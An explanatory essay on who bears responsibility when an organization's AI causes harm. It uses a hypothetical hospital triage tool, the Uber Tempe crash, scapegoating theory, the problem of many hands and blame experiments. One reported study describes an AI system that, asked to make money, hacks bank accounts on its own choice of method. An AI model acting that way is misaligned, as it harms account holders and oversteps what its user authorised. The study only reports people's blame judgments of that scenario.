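# Assigning responsibility for AI harms: individual staff or the deploying organization

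## Who can be held responsible when an organization's AI causes harm?

Organizations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort patients, drive vehicles, screen job applicants and flag fraud. When one of these systems contributes to a death, an injury or a loss, employers holding disciplinary hearings, judges hearing lawsuits and prosecutors choosing whom to charge have to decide who is responsible. Responsibility falls on people and organizations, because no legal system recognizes an AI as a legal person and most philosophers deny that it is a moral agent. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do.

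People who favour blaming individuals argue that a company acts only through its staff, and that staff take more care when their own careers are at stake. People who favour penalizing the organization reply that staff work under conditions the organization sets, so replacing one employee leaves those conditions unchanged. The dispute is partly about fairness and partly about which approach does more to prevent the same kind of failure from happening again.

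A hypothetical hospital has bought an AI triage tool that reads a patient's symptoms and test results and recommends either urgent care or discharge. The tool recommends sending one patient home, a nurse approves the recommendation, and the patient dies. A manager had raised the nurse's load from 15 checks an hour to 60, which cut the time for each check from four minutes to one. An IT lead had turned down the tool's alerts, and an executive had approved the tool even though it missed urgent cases in a small trial before full use. The hospital's assumed chance of a fatal miss each year is 20% at one minute per check and 5% at four minutes.

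### The candidates

The nurse is the operator, the employee who uses, watches or checks the AI system when it fails. Other staff who could be held responsible are the engineer who configured the system (here the IT lead), the manager who set the workload and the executive who authorized the purchase. The hospital is the deploying organization, or deployer, meaning the body that uses an AI system in its own work, whether or not it built the system. The European Union's AI Act similarly defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", as quoted by VDE, a German engineering association. The last candidate is the developer, which built the tool and sold it to the hospital.

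Sometimes the developer and the deployer are the same company. In March 2018, a test car running Uber's own automated driving system killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was looking down towards her phone. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, gives her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

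Her working conditions resembled the nurse's. Managers could check on operators after the fact but rarely did, and the company had removed the second operator from the car, according to the summary of the findings in ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine. The public broadcaster KQED reported from the preliminary investigation that the car's emergency braking did not work while the computer was driving and that the system could not alert the operator. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, so she alone carried criminal liability, as Porter and colleagues point out.

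### Four meanings of "responsible"

Much of the argument over cases like this one goes wrong because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart began his classification of them, which *Hart on Responsibility* examines, with the story of a drunken sea captain. The captain was responsible for his passengers, meaning he had a duty to keep them safe. He insisted the storms were responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning they caused it. A court then found him responsible, meaning liable. Porter and colleagues adapt Hart's list to AI and attach a test to each meaning.

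**Causing the harm** is the easiest test to pass. A person is a cause if their action was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome, even if it was not the only part or the most important one. The nurse's approval and the executive's both pass. The manager's case is less certain, because a fatal miss can also happen at four minutes per check. On the assumed figures, the fast pace accounts for 15 of the 20 percentage points of yearly risk, so it probably contributed to this death, but nobody could prove that it did.

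**Being to blame** requires more. The person must have caused the harm, been able to choose otherwise, and been in a position to foresee the result. They must also have fallen short of a duty or of an ordinary standard of care for others. A nurse who could neither slow down nor refuse the work has a strong case that they had no real choice. The executive, who had seen the pilot results, has a weak case that the harm was unforeseeable. There may be nobody who meets all these conditions, which philosophers call a responsibility gap, or the fault may be spread over so many contributors that each one's share seems small, which they call the problem of many hands.

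It is also unclear whether a hospital itself can be to blame, over and above the people in it. Porter and colleagues say it can, but only in a weak sense, because they take an institution's moral agency to reduce in the end to that of its members. They concede that this is a simplification. If they are right, blaming the hospital means blaming some of its people without yet saying which ones.

**Legal liability** has its own rules, which vary by country. In the common-law systems of England and the United States, a crime usually requires both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. Negligence, the usual ground for a civil claim, requires that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees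 commit in the course of their work, even if the employer is not to blame.

**The duty to prevent the next harm** comes with a role, according to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper that describes it as an obligation to guard against the harms that one's activities impose on others. A manager who joins the hospital a week after the death bears no blame for it but has this duty in full. Porter and colleagues add that a duty of this kind should be clear, suited to its context, free of conflict with the person's other duties, and achievable with the support the person has, so it can hardly require someone to catch every error at 60 checks an hour.

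The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach in its rules for high-risk systems, which begin to apply in December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a deployer that finds a risk to health must also stop using the system and warn its provider and the authorities.

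In an experiment reported in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors answered separate questions about the AI's deployer, its user and the victim, including whether each had clearly contributed to the harm and whether each should have prevented it.

Applied to the hospital, the four tests pick out different people:

| | Caused the death? | To blame? | Liable? | Duty to prevent the next one |
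|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Yes, by approving the discharge | Little, if one minute was too short and refusing was not an option | Possibly, in negligence | Report the miss and the time pressure |
| IT lead | Only if an alert would have appeared | Depends on what the IT lead knew about the alerts | Possibly | Restore the alerts |
| Manager | Probably | Yes, if the danger of the faster pace was foreseeable | Possibly | Cut the load |
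| Executive | Yes, by approving the tool | Yes, having seen the pilot | Possibly | Fix or withdraw the tool |
| Hospital | Yes, through its staff | Through its members | Yes, if any of its staff were negligent | Make sure that all of the above happens |
| Developer | Yes, by supplying the tool | Depends on what it knew and told the hospital | Possibly | Correct the tool and warn other buyers |

### The sanctions

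Against a person, the available sanctions are:

- **Discipline**: a warning, compulsory retraining, demotion or suspension, at the employer's discretion.
- **Dismissal.**
- **Loss of licence**: a professional regulator bars the person from the occupation, which is often worse than losing one job.
- **Damages**: a civil court orders the person to compensate the victim or the family.
- **Prosecution**, which can end in a criminal record, a fine or prison.

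A single error can lead to several of these proceedings. Medical Protection, a membership body that defends doctors, helps its members with negligence claims, medical council inquiries, disciplinary procedures and inquests, which establish how someone died and do not punish anyone. The nurses and doctors nearest the patient can also lose their licences, a sanction that does not apply to the IT staff and most of the managers who set the conditions they work in.

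Against an organization, the list is shorter:

- **Damages**, for its own negligence or for that of its staff.
- **A fine**, from a regulator or a criminal court.
- **An outside monitor**: an independent person, usually paid by the organization, who checks for a set period that it is making the changes it promised.
- **Loss of permission to operate**, for instance a hospital's licence or a company's permit to test vehicles on public roads.

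Nobody can imprison a hospital, and the money it pays comes from other people. These are the shareholders in a private company and, as Medical Protection notes, ultimately the taxpayers in Britain's National Health Service.

### Scapegoating and fair blame

Scapegoating means blaming one person out of proportion to that person's control, knowledge and fault, so that others escape blame. In *The Temptations of Scapegoating*, a law-review article that sorts scapegoats into types, Yeager (2019) writes, "Scapegoats overpay for their part." Some scapegoats are innocent. The type that matters most for AI failures is guilty, but accusers overstate what this person did by understating or ignoring what others did.

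Yeager's example is Eddie Slovik, an American private whom the army shot for desertion in January 1945. Slovik had deserted twice. But more than 40,000 American soldiers deserted in the European theatre during the war. Courts martial convicted 2,864 of them and sentenced 49 to death, and the army carried out only Slovik's sentence. So a nurse who did make a mistake can still be a scapegoat.

Punishing someone junior is not in itself scapegoating. In a 1907 California case, six men planned a burglary and abandoned it, and one of them then shot a police officer. The court convicted all six of murder, including Kauffman, who was unarmed and had his hands up. In Yeager's view, holding Kauffman responsible alongside the gunman was not scapegoating, but it would have been if the gunman had gone free. This comparative test seems incomplete, because a hospital that dismissed the nurse, the manager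 and the executive alike would leave nobody unpunished but would still punish the nurse too harshly. Fair individual accountability requires a sanction that fits the person's own control, knowledge and fault, and an equally serious look at everyone else who contributed.

Scapegoating can happen without malice. Yeager observes that the people who control an enterprise are often the best hidden, so an honest investigation may reach only the minor players. In the hospital, the patient's record shows the nurse's approval with a name and time, while the decision to go from 15 checks to 60 may be recorded only in a staffing spreadsheet. Formal roles also make scapegoating easier. *Scapegoating in the Organization* (Djabi and Sitte de Longueval, 2020) reports from earlier studies that members of an organization will accuse the colleague officially responsible for an incident even when they know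 that this colleague could not have foreseen it or lacked the power to prevent it.

A nurse who signs off an AI system's recommendations can be blamed for failures they had little control over, a position the researcher M. C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Doctors' representatives call it a "liability sink". Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) describes how a doctor may face a claim for following a bad recommendation or for rejecting a good one. Medical Protection defends doctors against such claims, so it has an interest in the remedy it wants, which is to move liability to developers and suppliers.

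Individuals can also shift blame onto the organization. Bailey (1997), in *Individual Scapetribing and Responsibility Ascriptions*, uses "scapetribing" to mean blaming an organization or a system to excuse one's own conduct. An executive who personally approved an AI tool after a bad pilot does this by calling a patient's death "a system failure".

### Repeat failures

A repeat failure is a later failure of the same kind, in the same organization or among others who could have learned from the first. A second fatal miss under a different nurse counts, as does one at another hospital that bought the same tool and set the same pace after the first death became known. A leak of patient records at the first hospital does not count. It can be hard to decide whether two failures are of the same kind. Suppose the hospital fixes its triage tool and then buys an AI system that recommends drug doses,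 with a pharmacist who has one minute to approve each. Although the software is new, it makes sense to count a resulting death as a repeat, because the human check is again too hurried to catch errors.

Repeats are also hard to observe, because serious failures are rare even where nothing has improved. If the hospital dismisses the nurse but keeps the pace at one minute, and the replacement is no better or worse, the yearly risk of a fatal miss stays at 20%, and the chance of three years without one is about 51%. If the hospital goes back to four minutes, that chance is about 86%. About half of the hospitals that replaced only the nurse could therefore cite three years without a fatal miss as proof that dismissal had worked.

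## Why is responsibility hard to assign when many people contributed?

In the hospital example, the nurse, the IT lead, the manager and the executive may each have contributed to the patient's death, and each can point to the others. The nurse had one minute to decide. The manager set that pace but relied on a tool the executive had approved, and the executive relied on a nurse to catch the tool's mistakes. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this difficulty the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials shape a policy that it is hard "even in principle" to say who is morally responsible for the result.

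### Thompson's test for individuals

Thompson rejects the two usual ways of assigning responsibility. The first is to blame the person with the most authority, which at the hospital would be the chief executive. Superiors control their subordinates only loosely, so this can punish someone who could not have prevented the harm. It can also punish nobody, because a leader who announces "I take full responsibility" often ends the inquiry without facing personal consequences. The second is to blame everyone in the group equally, or to blame the group but no individual in it. A nurse who had complained in writing about the 60 checks an hour would then be as blameworthy as the manager who ordered them.

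Thompson's alternative is personal responsibility, under which people are morally responsible for an outcome insofar as their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Causation is only a minimum requirement. Ignorance and compulsion come in degrees, so two people who both helped to cause a death can be responsible to different extents. In *Restoring Responsibility*, Thompson adds that these degrees of responsibility, unlike degrees of fault in law, need not match shares of the compensation.

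Several people can each be fully responsible for the same outcome under a measure of causal responsibility by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, on which *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* builds. This differs from the common view of blame as a fixed total, where more for the executive leaves less for the nurse. A person's score is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other people's actions that would have to change before this person's action decided the outcome. If a committee of 11 elects a candidate by 6 votes to 5, k is 0 for each of the six winning voters, so each scores 1 and their scores add up to 6. If the vote is 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6. The nurse and the executive also each score 1, because the patient would not have gone home if either had refused approval.

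Those equal scores leave out what each contributor knew and could have done. Thompson addresses this by examining the excuses officials make.

The manager might say that any other manager with the same budget would have raised the workload too. Thompson rejects this excuse, even though it is often true in organizations, where one person can usually replace another. If it cleared this manager, it would clear every possible replacement, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson is more sympathetic to an official who stays in a bad post because a successor would do worse. The 1980 article's example is Kurt Gerstein, an SS officer who stayed on to keep a more willing man out of the job.

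The excuse "It wasn't my job" works only for people whose role was remote from the harm, such as the lawyer who read the hospital's purchase contract. It is weaker for a consultant who recommended the tool, because an adviser's responsibility depends on how much influence the advice had, even when someone else made the final decision.

The executive will probably plead ignorance, on the grounds that nobody could have known that this nurse would miss this patient. According to Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, that excuse fails if the executive should have known that mistakes of this kind were probable. Thompson's example of a predictable fault is that safety is compromised when staff have strong incentives to work fast. Ignorance also fails as an excuse if the person chose it or was negligent in not finding out.

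Finally, the nurse and the manager might both say that they had no choice. Thompson thinks officials who say this usually mean that they did not choose their options, like the sea captain in Aristotle who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The right response is to list the options they really had. Perhaps the manager had to get more patients through with the same staff but could have kept the tool away from patients with chest pain. The nurse could only approve, hold up the queue, or report that the pace was unsafe, and the hospital may discipline people for the last two.

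Whether anyone counts as a cause also depends on how investigators describe the outcome. Thompson points out that nobody may qualify as a cause of "the environmental harm" from an oil spill, even though several people clearly caused the failure to take the usual precautions at the well. At the hospital, nobody can prove that the faster pace caused this death, but an inquiry into who caused the one-minute checks will quickly identify the manager.

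### Four barriers in computing

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996 and added three further obstacles to accountability. By accountability Nissenbaum meant having to answer for what one has done, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes from legal liability to compensate. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) restate the four barriers for machine learning:

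- **Many hands**: many people contribute to a system, so no one person seems responsible for its effects.
- **Bugs**: developers shrug off errors as unavoidable in any software.
- **The computer as scapegoat**: people blame the machine as if it were a moral agent.
- **Ownership without liability**: companies own the software and profit from it while denying responsibility for what it does.

A standard illustration is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, several of them fatal. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, a university case study, applies all four barriers to it. The manufacturer had used software in place of some of the physical safety devices on earlier machines, and at first told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. Operators had grown used to frequent, cryptic error messages and to pressing a key to continue.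 Fritz Hager, a physicist at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, helped find one of the faults by working with the operator to reproduce it.

At the hospital with the triage tool, the executive can say that every model makes mistakes, the manager can say that the computer sent the patient home, and the developer can point to a clause in the contract. The executive's statement is true, but it does not excuse the executive. Everyone knew the tool would make mistakes, and the pilot had indicated which ones, so the hospital had reason to give nurses time to catch them.

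Of the four barriers, only many hands comes from how large organizations work. The other three are things people say or put into contracts, so courts, regulators and employers can refuse to accept them.

### A responsible group with no responsible members

Thompson's problem is partly that the right people are hard to find. Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart define the problem more strictly in their 2015 book, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. As quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they say it occurs when a collective can reasonably be "held morally responsible for an outcome" but none of its individual members can. They distinguish five senses of responsibility and accept that the problem can arise in each. Accountability, blame and liability look back, while the duty to bring something about and the virtue of taking on such duties look forward. A hospital can therefore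 have many people who are to blame for a patient's death but nobody with a duty to prevent similar deaths.

TU Delft's teaching material *The Problem of Many Hands* gives a simple case. A laboratory researcher studies a new fire-resistant material, a designer makes firefighters' outfits from it, the director of the fire brigade hires the designer, and a fourth person cleans the outfits. The material turns out to become carcinogenic in certain conditions, though all four people did ordinary jobs in an ordinary way.

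The hospital example does not meet the strict definition, at least for blame, because the executive had seen the pilot results. It would with a few changes. Suppose the pilot had found that nurses with four minutes per patient caught nearly all of the tool's misses, and the executive approved the tool for that reason. The manager never received the pilot report and raised the pace because of the developer's accuracy figures. The IT lead turned down the alerts because nurses complained of false alarms, and assumed that they were still spending four minutes on each patient. The nurse did not know that the alerts had changed. Accident researchers would call the turned-down alerts a latent condition. Together the staff knew enough to foresee the death, but no one person did.

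Thompson would probably still ask why the pilot report went no further than the executive's desk. A competent executive knows that managers under pressure speed things up, and could have made the four minutes a written condition of approval. Many apparent shortfalls in individual responsibility get smaller once someone asks who should have passed the information on. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, similarly complain that some philosophers conclude too quickly that individual responsibility must fall short in principle.

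In other work, Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility in the original hospital example looks fragmented, because the nurse is responsible for approving this discharge, the manager for the one-minute limit, and the executive for using a tool that was known to miss urgent cases. An investigator who wants a single culprit may mistake this for a void, or may blame the nurse, whose decision was closest to the death.

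### Can an organization itself be to blame?

The strict definition assumes that a group can be to blame when none of its members are. If Porter and colleagues are right that an institution's moral agency reduces to that of its members, this is impossible, because a hospital whose members are all blameless would be blameless too.

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation is a moral agent in its own right. Every corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who decides what and rules for recognizing a decision as the company's own. French imagines three executives deciding whether the Gulf Oil Corporation will join a uranium cartel. Each may vote for private reasons, but if they follow the procedure and the decision to join fits company policy, French thinks the company has joined for its own reasons and can sensibly be said to have intended to.

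French shows that a decision can count as the company's. Philip Pettit argued in 2007 that the company's view can also differ from the views of the people in it, which does not follow from French's point. Pettit's example is a firm owned by its workers, who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for protection against electrocution. The same structure applies to a three-person hospital committee deciding whether to approve an AI tool. Its rules require it to approve a tool if the tool is accurate enough, nurses will have time to check it, and the alerts will catch what the nurses miss.

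| | Accurate enough? | Time to check? | Alerts will work? | Approve the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | **Yes**, 2–1 | **Yes**, 2–1 | **Yes**, 2–1 | **No**, 0–3 |

If the committee votes on the three questions and applies its rules, it approves a tool that every member thinks it should reject. If it votes directly on approval, it rejects the tool while officially holding that the tool meets every requirement, and it cannot give the developer a coherent reason. Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure that treats all members alike and all propositions alike can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgments for every combination of members' opinions. To be consistent, a group must therefore sometimes hold views that most of its members reject.

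Suppose the committee votes question by question and a patient dies. Member B was right that nurses would not have time, and all three members privately opposed the tool. Pettit concludes that in such cases the group can be responsible for a decision even though none of its members is. Braham and van Hees report this as the "problem of no hands". In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit set three conditions for holding a group responsible: it must face a morally significant choice, be able to understand and weigh the evidence about its options, and have enough control to choose between them. A hospital with a procurement process seems to meet all three.

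Individualists reply that the members contributed more than the example suggests. Every one of the three majorities was 2–1, so each member cast two votes, either of which would have blocked approval if reversed. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, all three members score 1. If they saw the table above, each of them could also have pointed out that none of them wanted approval, and stopped. The paradox seems to excuse people only when nobody can see the whole table. That may be common, since a hospital may leave accuracy to a procurement team, checking time to the nursing managers and alerts to the IT department, and never compare the three opinions.

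The broader individualist objection is that only people intend things, feel guilt and suffer punishment. The hospital cannot feel ashamed, and fining it may leave less money for staff, including a nurse who had protested. Thompson also makes part of this point, arguing that whatever one says about the organization, its individual members bear the consequences and individual officials have to respond.

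List and Pettit accept that a group acts only through its members. They argue that the group's judgments do not follow from its members' judgments one by one, and that a group with procedures for hearing criticism and changing its rules can respond to blame. Pettit adds that if we never held groups responsible, people could organize themselves to do harm for which nobody would answer. Marion Smiley concedes more in *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*, agreeing that groups cannot intend or act in the sense critics require, but argues that this requirement belongs to one Kantian idea of responsibility and that others are available. Liability has never required everyone who pays to be at fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* sets out the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's types of group liability, which include arrangements in which a whole group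 answers for the faults of a few members.

Thompson doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, since a court can fine an organization whether or not it is a moral agent. That seems right about fines, but the voting paradox still matters for preventing repeat failures. If the hospital dismissed all three committee members, three new members with the same spread of opinions would approve the same tool under the same rules, so someone has to change the rules to prevent a repeat.

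### What AI changes

The problem of many hands arises only when many people contribute, but a responsibility gap could open even if one person had built and run the whole system. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* summarizes Andreas Matthias's 2004 argument that a machine that goes on learning can come to behave in ways its programmers could not foresee, so they lack the knowledge and control that blame requires. The machine cannot take the blame either, because it is not a moral agent. Da Silva's review of the debate, *Responsibility Gaps* (2024), describes a gap more generally as a mismatch between the responsibility we can assign under leading theories and the amount we strongly intuit someone should bear.

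Matthias's argument is weaker when applied to the organization that uses the machine. Nobody at the hospital could have predicted that the tool would send this particular patient home, and perhaps nobody could explain afterwards why it did. But Thompson's standard requires only that mistakes of that kind were probable, and the pilot had shown that they were. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (Blog of the APA, 2025) also doubts that there is a responsibility gap in most corporate uses of AI, because the deployer typically has decisive control over the system's goals, guardrails and monitoring.

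The remaining failures are ones nobody had reason to expect. For example, a tool might pass its pilot and then start missing urgent cases because the hospital changed the layout of its patient records. Perhaps nobody is responsible for the first such death. Later deaths are harder to excuse, because the hospital would have noticed the problem if it had compared the tool's recommendations with what happened to its patients.

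Scholars disagree about whether AI creates a new problem of responsibility. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the AI responsibility gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of collective agency. Constantinescu and Kaptein (2025) argue that organizations' use of large language models makes the old problem of many hands worse, because responsibility then depends on many agents, levels and interactions.

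*Accountability for large language models in health care* (2026) takes the same view and describes a case much like the hospital's. A patient follows a chatbot's triage advice and is harmed by a late diagnosis. The clinician did not write the advice, the institution had approved the chatbot for a less risky purpose, and the vendor disclaims clinical liability. The article names three features of language models that make the older gaps worse: they can do many different tasks, they write persuasively, and authority over them is split among vendors, health systems and users. The range of tasks may matter most to a deployer. A triage tool that only recommends care or discharge is hard to use for anything else, but staff can use a chatbot for many other tasks, and the person who approved it may never know.

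On this evidence, AI mostly enlarges an old problem. It adds contributors outside the organization and makes it harder to find out why a system produced a given result, so everyone involved knows a little less. But it rarely leaves them unaware that this kind of tool makes this kind of error, and that knowledge is usually enough to find someone at fault.

It does, however, make two practical failures more likely, which *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* distinguishes. Sometimes investigators cannot identify who is to blame, perhaps because the hospital kept no record of who turned down the alerts. At other times the person blamed had little control over what happened, like a nurse in the moral crumple zone. Better records would solve the first problem but would not help the nurse.

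### Naming the responsible people in advance

Thompson admits that the test for individuals has limits, because even after investigators have found every contributor and blamed each one fairly, the harm may be far greater than anything those people did. To address this gap, Thompson proposes making people responsible for the organization's design. Investigators first separate structural defects from individual errors. The organization then appoints named people to monitor the structure and to change it, or recommend changes, when necessary. If the same kind of failure happens again, everyone knows whom to ask about it, however many people contributed.

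Preventing a repeat of a failure requires an honest account of who did what the first time. Thompson criticizes the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 for choosing not to judge individuals. Its members wanted to identify lessons, and one of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Thompson accepts that the choice was politically understandable, but thinks an analysis that leaves out individual responsibility is a poor guide for later decision-makers.

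*Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2026) similarly proposes assigning responsibility before any harm occurs. Each of six functions, including validating the model, checking its output and detecting harm, must have a clearly assigned owner. At the hospital, one named person would be responsible for discharge checks. That person would need the authority to overrule the manager who wanted 60 checks an hour. Otherwise, they would be blamed for failures they had no power to prevent.

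Thompson sets two requirements for such overseers, which mirror the test for individuals. They must be independent, so that they do not act under pressure, and knowledgeable, so that they do not act in ignorance. It is hard to meet both requirements. If nurses start approving discharges without reading them, the person who knows is probably a close colleague, and an outside inspector may not find out until a patient dies.

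## Whom do people blame when an AI system was involved?

Elish named the moral crumple zone after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator of an automated system similarly takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. A faulty part caused the autopilot to disconnect, and the pilots then made a series of fatal errors. The fault was known, and the airline was already replacing the part on other aircraft. According to Elish, the public and the official investigators still focused on the pilots and treated the part as an afterthought.

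In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery calls this kind of evidence anecdotal, which seems fair. The pilots did make mistakes, and a case history cannot show how much blame they would have received if a human colleague had handed them the controls. An experiment can measure the difference by keeping the operator's conduct the same and changing only whether the partner is a human or a machine.

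### Drivers and judges

Avery gave 30 jury-eligible Americans 16 accident reports each. In every report, a partly self-driving car alerted its driver to take over and a crash followed. Participants rated who was at fault from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), and the average was 12.5. No report averaged more than 28, even when the crash came moments after the handover. Research suggests that drivers need at least five seconds, and sometimes as many as 40, to regain proper control.

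The scale may have produced some of this result, because someone who thinks that software cannot be at fault can only place the mark near the driver. The more informative versions are therefore the two in which Avery replaced "the AI" with its developers or with the company that created it, using 30 new participants for each. The averages were 12.5 and 15.4, barely different from before. Another 35 people gave much the same answers whether the question was about fault, blame, cause or legal liability.

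Avery tested whether people simply blame whoever acts last. The 130 participants read about a judge who followed a recommendation to set bail at $40,000, when $5,000 would have been more usual. The defendant, a young Black man, could not pay and spent a long time in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges, and auditors later suspected racial bias. Half the participants read that the recommendation came from an AI and half that it came from a human expert. On a scale where 0 put the fault on the judge and 50 meant equal fault, the average was 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the expert. Participants therefore blamed the judge more when the adviser was an AI, even though the judge behaved identically in both versions.

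Avery's explanation is that people look for someone who can tell right from wrong. Participants rated the judge's moral capacity at 63 out of 100, the human expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18. They tended to assign more fault to those they rated higher, though the link was weak.

The samples were small, and participants read short stories online without hearing from lawyers or witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. They also could not blame a deployer, because they were not asked to rate the court system that adopted the bail tool.

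### Sharing a task with an AI

The same pattern appears when the human and the AI work side by side. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people recruited online. In each scenario, a bank employee processed loan applications with either an AI system or a human colleague. An internal investigation then blamed the team for an error, such as discriminatory lending, without identifying which member had made it. Participants divided the responsibility between the two. Some judged a fictional employee, and others imagined being the employee.

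| Experiment | Whom participants judged | Employee's share with an AI partner | Employee's share with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Themselves | 47.8% | 40.8% |
| 2 (602 people), serious harm | Someone else | 64.6% | 51.4% |
| 2, minor harm | Someone else | 65.0% | 53.8% |
| 3 (296 people) | Themselves | 58.9% | 48.5% |
| 4 (601 people) | Someone else | 64.1% | 55.1% |
| 4 | Themselves | 55.6% | 45.3% |

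An AI partner raised the human's share of the blame by 7 to 13 points in every comparison. This happened even when participants were judging themselves, although people usually try to avoid blame for shared failures.

Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is autonomy. Participants saw the employee as freer to make decisions than the AI, and in the second experiment this difference accounted for a little under half of the effect. They also saw less of a mind in the AI than in a human colleague, including less ability to tell right from wrong, but this did not explain whom they held responsible. That counts somewhat against Avery's explanation. Judgments of responsibility seem to depend more on whether the AI looks free to choose than on whether it has a conscience.

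The researchers did not preregister the experiments (publish their plan of analysis in advance), and every scenario involved bank loans. They also treat an even split between the employee and the AI as the rational answer, because nothing in the story suggests that either was more at fault. But if an AI cannot bear responsibility at all, as Porter and colleagues hold, someone else must bear its half. The obvious candidates are the employee and the bank that introduced the system, but the response scale did not include the bank.

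### The nurse, the IT staff and the board

The experiment closest to the hospital example does include the organization. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference paper, reports two studies with 780 participants in total. In the scenario, an AI triage tool wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the tool, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

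The first study, with 260 people, varied the nurse's power over the tool. In one version the tool could act only with the nurse's authorization, in another it acted alone unless the nurse intervened, and in a third nobody could intervene once it was running. Participants rated the nurse about equally responsible in the first two versions, although regulators and scholars care a great deal about the difference between approving each decision and being able to override it. They rated the nurse far more responsible in both of these versions than in the third, by roughly 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Ratings of the IT staff and the board also shifted by at least 0.7 standard deviations, presumably in the opposite direction, while the tool's rating did not change.

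People blame operators even when their only control is a manual override. If a hospital stopped requiring a nurse to approve discharges and asked the nurse to intervene only when something looked wrong, the public would probably blame the nurse just as much for the next death.

The second study, with 520 people, varied how well anyone controlled the tool, using two conditions that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven set for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the considerations that people would find morally decisive, and at least one person must understand its abilities, limits and likely effects. When the tool failed these conditions, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but they did not hold the nurse less responsible.

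This is probably the best evidence for the moral crumple zone, but it also limits the idea. Participants blamed senior people more when the system was badly designed, although the effect was small and explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in ratings. They did not blame a nurse any less for supervising a system that nobody properly understood.

Outside the laboratory, people may well blame the nurse more. The researchers told participants what the IT staff and the board had done, but a real patient's record may not show this.

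### When people blame the machine

People sometimes blame the AI more than the person using it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people in Britain and the United States about a user who asked an AI system to generate money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. In a second experiment, with about 160 people, the ratings depended on who had chosen the crime. Participants rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47 when the user ordered the hacking, but rated the AI's at 74 and the user's at 50 when the AI chose the method itself.

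Carro and Lagnado list earlier studies with similarly conflicting results. Some found that people blame self-driving vehicles more than the humans involved, while one set of healthcare studies found little difference in blame between humans and AI.

Much of the conflict seems to come from differences in who could make the final decision. Avery's drivers could steer, the judge signed the bail order, and a nurse with an override could have stopped the tool. The user in the hacking story made an innocent request and had no chance to veto the result. An operator whose employer has formally put them in charge of an AI system will usually look more like the judge than the user, even if they have little real control.

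The form of the question matters too. Carro and Lagnado asked about each party separately, so participants could blame both heavily, whereas Avery and Nyilasy and colleagues mostly had them choose a point on a scale between two parties. The studies also compare different things. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people blame a human more when the human's partner is an AI than when it is another human. People can do this and still blame the AI more than the human, and in the first experiment participants did put slightly over half of the responsibility on the AI.

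Finally, results depend on which parties the story includes. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer, participants saw the developer as a major cause and the user as less of one, while their view of the AI's part did not change. Nobody in these experiments seems to have excused the human because the AI was at fault, but some did when they could see that another human was at fault.

### How operators and managers see themselves

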